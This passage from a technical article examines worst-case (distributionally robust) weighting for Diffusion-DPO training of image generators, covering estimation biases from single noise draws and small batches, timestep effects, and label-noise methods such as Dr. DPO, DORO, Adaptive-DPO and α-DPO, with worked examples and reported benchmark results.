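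Suppose two groups make up 80% and 20% of the data and have plain losses of 0.40 and 0.60, so the average is 0.44. The label penalty raises the two losses to 0.50 and 0.65, and the worst prompts raise them further to 0.52 and 0.73. If the adversary can then move 10 percentage points from the first group to the second, the shares become 70% and 30%, and the average loss rises to $0.7\times0.52+0.3\times0.73\approx0.58$. Separate allowances for labels, prompts and shares make the method easy to adjust, but they also let the worst of all three occur together, so the model may be trained against a combination that seldom occurs in practice.

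Training alternates between the layers. For each example, the algorithm changes the prompt's embedding by gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for the size of the change. It then updates the group shares by exponential weights and brings them back inside their allowed set. Finally, it takes an ordinary gradient step on the model. The same altered prompt applies to both answers and to the reference model, so the margin remains a fair comparison.

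The prompt layer is the least exact. In theory the penalty should take the value that matches the radius, but Jian and Yang fix it in advance to save computation. In their main experiments they also take only one ascent step, with a step size of 0.001. At the smallest prompt radius in their search, 0.0001, the change to the embedding can be up to about 0.014 long. One step reaches that limit only if the gradient is longer than about 14. If the gradient is shorter, raising the radius does not change the altered prompt, which may be why the benefit of a larger prompt radius quickly levelled off in their tests.

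### What the radius does and how papers choose it

As the radius grows, reweighting sets move towards the single pair with the highest loss, and label sets move towards a model that learns nothing from the labels. For small radii the Kullback-Leibler worst case has a simple approximation:

$$\max_p\sum_i p_i\ell_i\;\approx\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ the variance across pairs. Training then minimises the average plus a penalty on the spread. In the four-pair example the variance is 0.435, and a radius of 0.0094, which corresponds to temperature 5, gives $0.80+0.09=0.89$, in line with the exact value.

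KLDPO fixes the temperature instead of the radius, so the radius changes during training. At the start every loss is $\log2$, so the weights are equal at any temperature. As the losses spread out, the same temperature corresponds to a larger radius. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the spread of the losses, which varies with $\beta$, the data and the stage of training.

The settings in the language-model experiments vary accordingly:

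| Method | What the developer sets | Values in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Temperature | 0.5 to 1 on GPT-2; 0.005 to 5 on Llama models |
| WDPO | Strength of the gradient penalty | 50 to 100 on GPT-2; 0.005 and 0.01 on Llama models |
| DPO-PRO | Chi-squared radius for each label | 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 |
| Group robust preference optimisation | No radius | All mixtures allowed |
| TPO | Group radius | 0.01 to 0.2 |
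| TPO | Prompt radius | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| TPO | Label radius | 0.001 to 0.2 |

The KLDPO setting varies by a factor of 1,000 and the WDPO setting by a factor of 20,000. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for GPT-2 and 0.01 for the Llama models, since a smaller $\beta$ shrinks the margins and brings the losses closer together. They tune both settings and report results for several values. A developer applying either method to an image generator could not reuse a value from these experiments.

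The radii of DPO-PRO are easier to interpret. When people split evenly on a pair, the three values let the probability move by about 4, 9 and 16 percentage points. Kim and colleagues report results for all three on their main benchmark and fix the radius at 0.1 for a second task.

Jian and Yang choose the radii by grid search, keeping the values with the highest average accuracy on a validation set. That set has the same group shares and preference rule as the training data, and its prompts are unaltered. It can therefore show how much a radius lowers accuracy without a shift, but not how much it helps under one, and selection on such data tends to favour small radii. In one benchmark, the training shares of six groups were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and the test used equal shares. Getting from one to the other requires moving about 32% of the total weight, but the largest group radius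 in the search allowed 20%, so the actual shift lay outside every group set they considered. Jian and Yang found that the label radius had more influence than the group radius, and that moderate values helped while overly large ones reduced accuracy.

If a radius has a measurable meaning, developers can estimate it from data instead of searching for it. The group radius is the largest change in group shares that a developer expects, which past usage records might suggest. Repeated judgements give a rough estimate of the label radius. If two annotators each depart from the majority view independently with probability $r$, they agree with probability $(1-r)^2+r^2$. In HPDv2, agreement was 93% for images from two models of very different quality, which implies $r\approx0.04$, and 65% for images from two similar models, which implies $r\approx0.23$. The corresponding best margins are about 3.3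 and 1.2, so a single label radius for the whole collection would be too large for the clear comparisons or too small for the close ones.

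## Putting worst-case weights on a denoising loss

Kullback-Leibler weights require nothing from training except a loss for each preference pair, which Diffusion-DPO supplies, so combining the two should take a few lines of code. However, as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned an image generator with worst-case weights on the Diffusion-DPO loss. A broad survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents distributionally robust DPO as a method for aligning language models.

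Several image papers come close to putting worst-case weights on a denoising loss. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pair's Diffusion-DPO loss by its own weight. Its method, Adaptive-DPO, lowers the weight of pairs that the model keeps ranking against the label, whereas worst-case training would raise it. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights timesteps and image regions instead of pairs. *α-DPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the divergence that training minimises, to try to make training robust to mislabelled pairs. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses CVaR on images, but only to steer sampling from a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5.

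The method below therefore combines published parts, and there are no test results for the combination. The losses in the worked examples are invented to show the arithmetic.

### One training step

Most of the steps for training with worst-case weights come from Fu and colleagues' training loop for Diffusion-DPO, with the weights taken from KLDPO. Their safeguard for the preferred image is left out.

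1. Draw a batch of preference pairs from the data.
2. For each pair, draw one timestep and one sample of noise, and add that noise to both images.
3. Run the model and the reference model on both noised images. The four denoising errors give the margin $m_i$ and the loss $\ell_i=-\log\sigma(m_i)$.
4. Compute the weights $p_i=\exp(\ell_i/\tau)/\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\tau)$ over the whole batch, and treat them as constants from here on.
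5. Take a gradient step on $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$.

Other ambiguity sets change only step 4. For example, Mandal and colleagues designed a minibatch algorithm for DPO on language models that uses a total variation set.

The weights must be constants because the gradient of the log-mean-exp loss is $\sum_i p_i\nabla\ell_i$, with no term for changes in the weights. If the software differentiates the weights as well, it multiplies pair $i$'s part of the update by

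$$1+\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell_p}{\tau},$$

where $\bar\ell_p$ is the weighted average loss. This factor is negative for any pair whose loss is more than $\tau$ below that average, so training would raise the loss on pairs that the model has already learned. With losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 at temperature 1, the weighted average is 1.31 and the factor for the easiest pair is −0.11. Adaptive-DPO and ToPO also block gradients through their weights, and both run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, so this part of the construction has working precedents.

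In plain Diffusion-DPO, a pair with a margin of 0 has 1.4 times the effect of a pair with a margin of 0.6. Worst-case weights at temperature 0.5 increase that ratio to 2.4.

### One draw is not the loss of a pair

For a language model, the loss in step 3 can be computed exactly, so the same pair always gives the same loss until the model changes. For a diffusion model, the loss of a pair is an average over all timesteps and all samples of noise, and each training step estimates it from a single draw. This is enough for plain preference optimisation, because the estimates average to the correct loss over many draws. With worst-case weights they no longer average to the correct value, because an exponential is applied to each loss before averaging.

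Write $u$ for a draw of timestep and noise, and $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss of pair $i$ at that draw. The exponential is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\ell_i(u)]/\tau\big)\Big)\;\le\;\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_u\big[\exp(\ell_i(u)/\tau)\big]\Big).$$

The left side is the worst case over pairs, while the right side, the target of single-draw weights, is the worst case over pairs, timesteps and noise jointly.

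Suppose there are two pairs and two timesteps, and the temperature is 0.5. Pair A has losses of 0.2 and 1.4, while pair B has 0.8 at both. Both pairs average 0.8, so averaging first gives each of them half the weight. Weighting single draws gives a different result:

| Draw | Loss | exp(loss/0.5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, timestep 1 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 5% |
| A, timestep 2 | 1.4 | 16.44 | 59% |
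| B, timestep 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 18% |
| B, timestep 2 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 18% |

Pair A now has about 64% of the weight, though the model does no worse on it than on pair B. The log-mean-exp loss rises from 0.80 to 0.97. CVaR has the same problem. The average loss is 0.80 over the worst half of the pairs, but 1.10 over the worst half of the draws.

The divergence of these weights from equal ones is 0.30. Moving weight from B to A accounts for 0.04 of this, and moving weight between A's two timesteps accounts for 0.26. The adversary therefore uses about 86% of its permitted divergence on timesteps. This does not protect against anything a developer would recognise as a distribution shift, because image generation runs through the whole range of timesteps whoever writes the prompt.

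For modest variation, a single draw treats a pair as if its loss were

$$\bar\ell_i+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_u(\ell_i)}{2\tau},$$

its average plus a bonus for being erratic. The bonus grows as the temperature falls, so the distortion is largest when the developer asks for the most protection.

Averaging over every timestep would still leave a smaller distortion. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) notes that Diffusion-DPO minimises an upper bound on the original preference loss. The bound is looser for pairs whose margins vary more across timesteps. For example, a pair with margins of 2 and −2 at two timesteps has the same average margin as a pair with 0 at both, so the original loss is 0.69 for both pairs. Under the bound, their average losses are 1.13 and 0.69, and worst-case weighting at temperature 0.5 gives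 the first pair 70% of the weight. A loose bound makes the approximation worse in plain training too, but in worst-case training it also changes how much the model learns from each pair.

Single draws also cause a problem for label sets, although these sets need no weights across the batch. In DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, the adversary shifts each label away from the image that the model favours, which adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of the margin. With single draws, the adversary can shift a pair's label in opposite directions at different timesteps. A pair with margins of 0.6 and −0.4 at two timesteps has an average margin of 0.1, but the average absolute value is 0.5, so the penalty is five times too large.

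### Bias from small batches

Step 4 also replaces the sum over the whole dataset with a sum over the batch, which biases the loss in the opposite direction. Because the logarithm is concave, the log-mean-exp of a random batch is on average lower than that of the full data. The weights are also biased, because a pair with a very high loss can dominate only the batches that contain it, and its weight there cannot exceed one.

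The four pairs with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 show the effect at temperature 1:

| Pairs per batch | Average log-mean-exp loss | Average weight on the hardest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 4 (all of them) | 1.05 | 0.59 |

With one pair per batch, every weight is 1 and the method is plain preference optimisation. Larger batches bring it closer to the intended worst case, with a remaining bias roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. This bias grows as the temperature falls, because a few exponentials then make up most of the sum.

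The single-draw bias raises the loss and the batch bias lowers it, but that is no reason to expect them to cancel usefully, because they affect the weights in different ways. Single draws put weight on the wrong pairs, and small batches weaken every weight, including those that should be large.

Image training often uses large batches, which reduce the bias from computing weights within each batch. Fu and colleagues used 2,048 pairs per update. At that size, practically every batch contains some examples of a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data, but about 13% of batches contain none of a kind that makes up 0.1%. A single processor cannot hold 2,048 pairs at once, so when Fu and colleagues timed training on one A100, they processed 16 pairs at a time and added up the gradients over 128 rounds. Computing weights separately in each group of 16 would bring the bias back.

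A developer can accumulate gradients and still weight pairs across the whole batch with almost no extra computation. The weight of a pair is $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch. The developer can therefore multiply each pair's gradient by its exponential, keep a running total of the exponentials, and divide the accumulated gradient by that total at the end. The result equals the gradient with weights over all 2,048 pairs. At low temperatures, the exponentials can become too large for the processor's number format, but subtracting the same constant from every loss prevents this.

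### Remedies and their cost

Averaging several draws per pair before computing the weight reduces the single-draw bias. In the example with pairs A and B, A's share falls from 64% with one draw to 58% with two independent draws and 54% with four. Taking one draw at each of the two timesteps works better, bringing A's share to exactly 50%. A real model has hundreds of timesteps, so a developer would take one draw from each of several ranges of timesteps. This removes most of the variation due to the timestep but leaves the variation due to noise.

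ToPO is a precedent for the extra computation, although it does not compute a worst case. At every update it runs the frozen reference model on both images at four fixed timesteps, from 50 to 949, and uses the differences in denoising error to decide which timesteps and regions to weight more heavily.

Four full draws take about four times as much computation per pair. A developer who keeps total computation fixed must cut the number of pairs per batch to a quarter, which makes the batch bias worse. Using the extra draws only for the weights takes less computation. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, three extra draws without a backward pass raise the total to about 2.5 times that of plain Diffusion-DPO.

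It also helps to exclude the draw used for the gradient from the average used for the weight. The weight then does not depend on the gradient's timestep, so it cannot favour a hard one. In the example, with only one draw for the weight, pair A would still get too much weight, but its updates would be split equally between the two timesteps instead of 92% falling on the harder one.

Instead of taking four draws at once, training can keep a running average of the loss for each pair, which requires storing only one number per pair. However, training rarely returns to the same pair. Zhang and colleagues count 959,000 training pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, and Fu and colleagues trained for 2,000 updates, so each pair comes up about four times, some 470 updates apart. The average would mix a few draws from quite different stages of the model. The data has about 59,000 unique prompts, so an average for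 each prompt would collect about 69 draws over the same run and be far more stable. But the adversary could then no longer separate an easy pair from a hard one with the same prompt.

Training can also keep a running average of the loss in each range of timesteps and subtract it before applying the exponential, so that the weight reflects how hard a pair is compared with others at similar timesteps. In the example, the average losses at the two timesteps are 0.5 and 1.1. Subtracting them leaves −0.3 and 0.3 for A and the reverse for B, so each pair gets half of the total weight. This adds almost no computation. However, it corrects only the part of the variation that pairs share, and the weights no longer solve an exact worst-case problem.

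To reduce the batch bias, training can divide by a running average of $\exp(\ell/\tau)$ over many past batches instead of the current batch's average alone. If the running average were exact, the hardest of the four pairs would receive its correct average weight of 0.59 even with two pairs per batch. But the weights in a batch would no longer sum to one. They would sum to about 0.5 in a batch of the two easiest pairs and 1.5 in a batch of the two hardest, so the size of the updates would vary by a factor of three. The average also lags behind the model. CVaR has a neater remedy because its loss at any fixed threshold is an ordinary average over pairs, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of it.

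### A larger margin with a worse winner

Even with exact weights, Diffusion-DPO could still widen the margin between the winner and the loser while the denoising errors on both rose. In Fu and colleagues' longer runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore and HPSv2 first improved and then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated, with artificial textures.

The cause lies in how the two halves of the update interact. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the errors on the winner and the loser. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's, with a factor $\lambda$ on the loser's half, changes the winner's error by about

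$$-\eta\big(\lVert g^w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g^w\!\cdot g^l\big).$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, raising the loser's error also raises the winner's. To a first approximation, the winner's error does not rise as long as $\lambda\le\lVert g^w\rVert^2/(g^w\!\cdot g^l)$. In Fu and colleagues' tests, computing this limit from gradients with respect to all the model's parameters increased the time per update from 183 to 314 seconds. Their method, Diffusion-SDPO, instead uses gradients with respect to the model's output, which took 184 seconds per update. It also multiplies the limit by $1-\mu$ as a safety margin.

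The allowance was large on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where $\mu$ was 0.9. At that setting, $\lambda$ is about 0.1 if the output gradients for the winner and loser are nearly equal, and the update is close to supervised fine-tuning on winners. This may explain much of the improvement in the average ImageReward score, which the safeguard raised from 0.17 to 0.62, compared with 0.66 for supervised fine-tuning. On Stable Diffusion XL, where $\mu$ was 0.6, the score rose only from 1.02 to 1.03.

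Worst-case weights depend only on the margin, so they would not reflect damage to the winner. Suppose the winner's error has risen by 0.0005 and the loser's by 0.0015, with a scale factor of 2,000. The margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13, so at temperature 0.5 this pair gets about a third of the weight of a pair the model has not yet learned. The pairs with the most badly damaged winners could be among those with the least weight.

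The weights could also make the damage worse. A pair with a low margin gets a larger update, and if its two gradients point in similar directions, that update raises the winner's error by more. Diffusion-SDPO can be combined with worst-case weights, because a weight multiplies both halves of a pair's update equally and leaves the limit on $\lambda$ unchanged. But the limit only covers the effect of a pair's update on its own winner. When one pair has 59% of the weight in a batch, its update also largely determines what happens to the other pairs' winners, and Diffusion-SDPO doesn't limit that effect. To make the worst case cover image quality, a developer would have to put the winner's error into the loss, for instance by adding a penalty whenever that error exceeds the reference model's.

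### Uneven learning across timesteps

The harm done by single-draw weights depends on how the loss varies with the timestep. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Kang, Lim and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set and divided the timesteps into ten ranges. In each range they measured the implicit reward, which is how far the model's denoising error on an image lies below the reference model's, and how often the winner had the higher reward. Both the size of the reward and its accuracy were lower at high-noise timesteps, where generation begins and the overall layout forms. They tested a model trained with their own method, which replaces the reference model during training, so the pattern may differ under plain Diffusion-DPO.

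An adversary tends to put more weight on low-noise timesteps, where the reward margins are larger, even if the model ranks pairs less accurately at high noise. At high noise the margins are small, so every loss is close to 0.69 whether the model ranks the pair correctly or not. At low noise, a wrong ranking produces a much higher loss. Suppose that at low noise the margin is 2 for 65% of pairs and −2 for the rest, while at high noise it is 0.2 for 55% and −0.2 for the rest. If half of all draws come from each range, single-draw weights at temperature 0.5 give the high-noise draws 14% of the weight instead of 50%. Most of the rest goes to pairs that the model ranks wrongly at low noise, where fine detail forms.

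Kang and colleagues judged that training should move the other way. They sampled high-noise timesteps more often and scaled up the margins there. Combined with their updates to the reference model, this gave the best scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on its own it made Diffusion-DPO worse:

| Training method | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| With more emphasis on high noise | 21.10 | 0.16 |
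| With an updated reference model | 21.88 | 0.58 |
| With both | 21.93 | 0.65 |

These results show that changing the emphasis between timesteps can halve the average ImageReward score or raise it, depending on the rest of the method. They do not establish that shifting the emphasis towards low noise would help.

Averaging each pair's loss over several draws before weighting would stop the adversary from choosing timesteps, but low-noise timesteps would still influence which pairs it chose. Margins vary most at those timesteps, so they account for most of the difference in average loss between pairs. A pair whose winner has the better composition could have an average loss close to that of other pairs, even if the model has learned nothing about composition from it. Normalising the margins within each range of timesteps before averaging would give composition more influence on the weights,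 but would also amplify a signal that Kang and colleagues found to be less accurate.

The same effect complicates future experiments. If a developer trained one model with single-draw weights and another with plain Diffusion-DPO, a difference in scores could come from the weights on pairs or from the shift in emphasis across timesteps. A third model would separate the two explanations if it were trained with equal weights on pairs but the same overall emphasis on each range of timesteps as the first model.

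## Wrong labels and minority tastes: which pairs should count for more

Worst-case weights emphasise the pairs with the highest losses. A loss is high when the model favours the image recorded as the loser, whether that record reflects an unusual taste or a mistake. Extra weight on these pairs therefore helps the model serve people whose tastes few others in the data share, but it also trains the model on mistakes by people who misread the prompt or clicked on the wrong image.

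The effect of a pair on an update is its weight times the slope of its loss, $1-\sigma(m)$. At temperature 1 the worst-case weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}=1/\sigma(m)$, so the effect is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\sigma(m)}{\sigma(m)} = e^{-m}.$$

Under worst-case weighting, a pair with a margin of −4 has 55 times the effect of a pair with a margin of 0, compared with twice the effect under plain preference optimisation. If the pair's label is wrong, it therefore does far more damage under worst-case weighting.

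### Dr. DPO uses the most favourable distribution

Methods for noisy labels usually do the opposite and reduce the weight of high-loss pairs. One of them is nevertheless called distributionally robust. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", to protect language models against label errors. Their abstract speaks of "optimizing against worst-case pairwise scenarios". The objective in the paper is

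$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho .$$

The quantity in brackets is the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, so the distribution that maximises the log-likelihood minimises the loss. Dr. DPO therefore trains on the most favourable distribution near the data rather than the worst one.

The solution has the same form as the Kullback-Leibler worst case, with a minus sign in the exponent:

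$$L = -\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}} .$$

This is the log-mean-exp loss of KLDPO with the temperature $\tau$ replaced by $-\beta'$. For the four pairs with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9, the change of sign nearly reverses the weights:

| Method | Weights on the four pairs | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference optimisation | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.80 |
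| Worst-case weights, temperature 1 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.18, 0.59 | 1.31 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.38, 0.31, 0.23, 0.07 | 0.50 |

The paper's own worked example is consistent with this reading. It has two pairs, one with a correct label and a log-likelihood of −0.1, the other with a flipped label and a log-likelihood of −1.0. At $\beta'=0.1$ the weights are about 2 and 0 (they average one, while the weights above sum to one), and the weighted sum of the log-likelihoods rises from −1.1 to −0.2. Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that the weights put more emphasis on the correct pair, but they are wrong to conclude that the weights also qualify as a worst-case distribution. The weights reduce the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas a worst-case distribution would put all the weight on the flipped pair and raise the loss to 2.0.

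The theoretical guarantee has the same problem. The theorem is supposed to show that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a term that shrinks with the sample size, is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct rankings. But the proof sets that loss equal to the expected log-likelihood. An upper bound on the log-likelihood is a lower bound on the loss, so it does not limit how badly the model can do. In the four-pair example, the Dr. DPO weights lie at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.13 from equal weights. Other distributions within that radius have average losses of up to about 1.15, and Dr. DPO does nothing to lower them. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that distributionally robust optimisation traditionally maximises a loss, but add that the criterion varies between applications.

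As a remedy for label errors, though, the method makes sense. At $\beta'=1$ the weight $e^{-\ell}$ equals $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model itself gives to the recorded label. The effect of a pair is then proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is largest for pairs that the model finds hard to rank and small for those it confidently ranks either way. Relative to a pair with a margin of 0, the effects are:

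| Margin | Plain | Worst-case weights, temperature 1 | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 54.6 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 7.39 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Giving less weight to high-loss pairs works if the model learns the correct labels first. The weights start out equal, so the common patterns in the data determine which way the margins move. Pairs that contradict those patterns then get higher losses and lose influence. If most of those pairs are mislabelled, the model gradually stops learning from wrong labels.

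### Flipped labels on language models

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by swapping winners and losers at random in the training data. They used Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 conversations with an assistant and Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of the baselines was Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models. Robust DPO has no ambiguity set. It assumes that labels flip with a known probability $\varepsilon$ and chooses a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on correct labels:

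$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m)-\varepsilon\,\varphi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \varphi(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m .$$

The simplification uses $\varphi(-m)=\varphi(m)+m$. Label smoothing adds a multiple of the margin, while Robust DPO subtracts one to compensate for how much the flipped pairs reduce the margin.

The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model's margin had the right sign:

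| Training labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate method at every level of label flipping. It beat plain DPO by 2.6 points on the original data and by 3.6 points with 40% of labels flipped, so much of its lead was present without any flipping. Wu and colleagues interpret its lead on the original data as a sign that the data already contained label errors.

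GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. There is no obvious reason why training on worse labels would improve a model's answers, so the win rate probably reflects more than how well the model learned the preferences. On the larger Llama 2 13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and plain DPO 59.1%.

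The best value of $\beta'$ fell as the share of flipped labels rose, so favouring low-loss pairs more strongly worked better on noisier data. Wu and colleagues suggest a default of 1. All these flips were random, so the tests show how the method performs when labels are wrong, but not how it affects a group of people with unusual preferences.

### Discarding outliers before taking the worst case

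DORO is a compromise between favouring high-loss pairs and ignoring them. Zhai and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for machine learning in general, and Wu and colleagues mention it as a response to the sensitivity of distributionally robust optimisation to outliers. DORO assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, removes the part whose removal lowers the worst case most, and then takes the worst case over what remains:

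$$\min_{P'}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}(P')}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat P=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon P'' .$$

Here $P''$ is the discarded part and $\mathcal{P}(P')$ is an ambiguity set around the rest. In practice, training sorts the losses in each batch, drops the highest ones and computes worst-case weights for the others. With the four earlier losses and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the pair with loss 1.9 gets no weight. At temperature 1, the other three get weights of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43, so the weights still rise with the loss up to the cut-off.

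This limits the damage from a few badly mislabelled pairs, but the cut-off depends only on the loss. If the pair with loss 1.9 came from someone with a rare taste, DORO removes the pair that worst-case training is meant to protect. A developer must also guess $\varepsilon$. A value below the true error rate leaves some wrong labels in the data, and these get the highest weights.

With an image generator, sorting a batch by loss would also be less reliable, because Diffusion-DPO estimates each pair's loss from a single random draw. The order would depend partly on chance, and a correctly labelled pair could be dropped because of an unfavourable draw.

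### Flipped labels on image generators

For image models, the most direct evidence on label errors comes from the Adaptive-DPO paper. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the altered data with three methods, and Stable Diffusion XL with Diffusion-DPO only. The table gives average ImageReward scores on 500 validation prompts. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.15 and Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.51.

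| Labels flipped | Diffusion-DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO | Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO is sensitive to label errors. Flipping 20% of the labels cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's gain from tuning by about half, and flipping 30% cut it by about two thirds. The larger model lost slightly less, about 58% of its gain with 30% flipped.

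Random flips weaken the training signal without reversing it, and in expectation they have the same effect as label smoothing. If everyone had agreed with the original labels, the model would still favour the right image in every pair, but less strongly. Real data already contains errors and disagreements, so the true share of unusual labels is higher than the flip rate. For example, if 10% of the labels already went against the majority, flipping a random 20% of all labels would raise that share to 26%.

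Robust DPO helped a little. Its formula needs the flip rate as an input and assumes that every pair is equally likely to be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' results on the original labels, it was slightly ahead of Diffusion-DPO, by 0.04 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.06 on Stable Diffusion XL, although they write that it brings no improvement on real-world data.

### How Adaptive-DPO picks out unusual pairs

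Adaptive-DPO estimates how suspicious each pair is, using the model being trained and averaged copies from earlier in training. Let $\delta_j$ be the margin of copy $j$ before multiplication by $\beta$. The method computes two quantities over the $M$ copies,

$$c = 1-\frac1M\sum_{j}\sigma(\rho\,\delta_j),\qquad s=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_j\big(\delta_j-\bar\delta\big)^2 ,$$

and multiplies them to get $u = s\,c$. The first is close to 1 when the copies rank the pair against its label, and the second is large when they disagree about the margin. The constant $\rho$ is a scale factor, set to 15. The loss for the pair is then

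$$-\frac{1}{1+k\,u}\,\log\sigma\big(m-\Gamma(u)\big),$$

where $k$ sets how strongly suspicion lowers the weight, and $\Gamma$ demands a larger margin from pairs with a low $u$. To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and sorted the pairs by $u$. The share of flipped pairs rose with $u$.

Because the measure multiplies $c$ by $s$, a pair that the model has firmly and steadily ranked against its label, perhaps the clearest sign of a label error, would count as much as a correctly labelled one. Take three copies with $\delta$ values of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, all of which rank the pair against its label. With $k=10$, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, $c$ is 0.94, $s$ is 0.04 and the weight is 0.73. If all three copies have −0.3 instead, $c$ rises to 0.99 but $s$ is zero, so the pair keeps its full weight. The copies rarely agree so exactly in practice, but the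 measure still responds mainly to pairs whose $\delta$ is changing.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scored 0.31 on ImageReward even with 30% of labels flipped, while plain Diffusion-DPO scored 0.16 on the original labels. The method led by 0.27 on the original labels and by 0.36 with 30% flipped, so, as with Dr. DPO, most of the advantage was present without added errors. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that Pick-a-Pic contains many unusual labels. They may be right, but supervised fine-tuning on the winning images alone also scored 0.31 on the original data, so a higher score need not come from handling errors better. On Stable Diffusion XL, the method led Diffusion-DPO by only 0.08.

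The score also depended heavily on the exact weighting formula. Replacing $u$ with its square root in the weight lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.21, and a sigmoid-shaped weight lowered it to 0.07, below plain Diffusion-DPO. Removing $\Gamma$ lowered it only to 0.41. Giving suspicious pairs less weight is therefore not enough by itself to produce the benefit, and a developer would need to tune the formula.

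A cruder way to deal with wrong labels is to relabel the data. Zhang and colleagues had four score models vote on every pair alongside the original human label, then trained with plain Diffusion-DPO on the majority label. This raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32. Adaptive-DPO still scored higher, even though ImageReward was one of the four voting models, which should have favoured relabelling. Relabelling and training together took 35 hours on eight V100 GPUs, about the same as the 32 hours for Adaptive-DPO, while plain Diffusion-DPO took 25.

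### Limiting the loss: α-DPO

Li and colleagues trace the problem in diffusion models to the DPO objective, which they argue is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence becomes very large wherever the model gives almost no probability to something that appears in the data, so the model must give some probability to everything, including mislabelled pairs. Their α-DPO uses an α-divergence instead, which lets the model concentrate on the main patterns and limits the influence of outliers. A schedule adjusts α during training according to the observed preferences. They report that α-DPO consistently beat existing methods on synthetic and real data.

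The simplest case is a single recorded label, to which the model gives probability $\sigma(m)$. In a common convention, the α-divergence between the two is

$$\frac{1-\sigma(m)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

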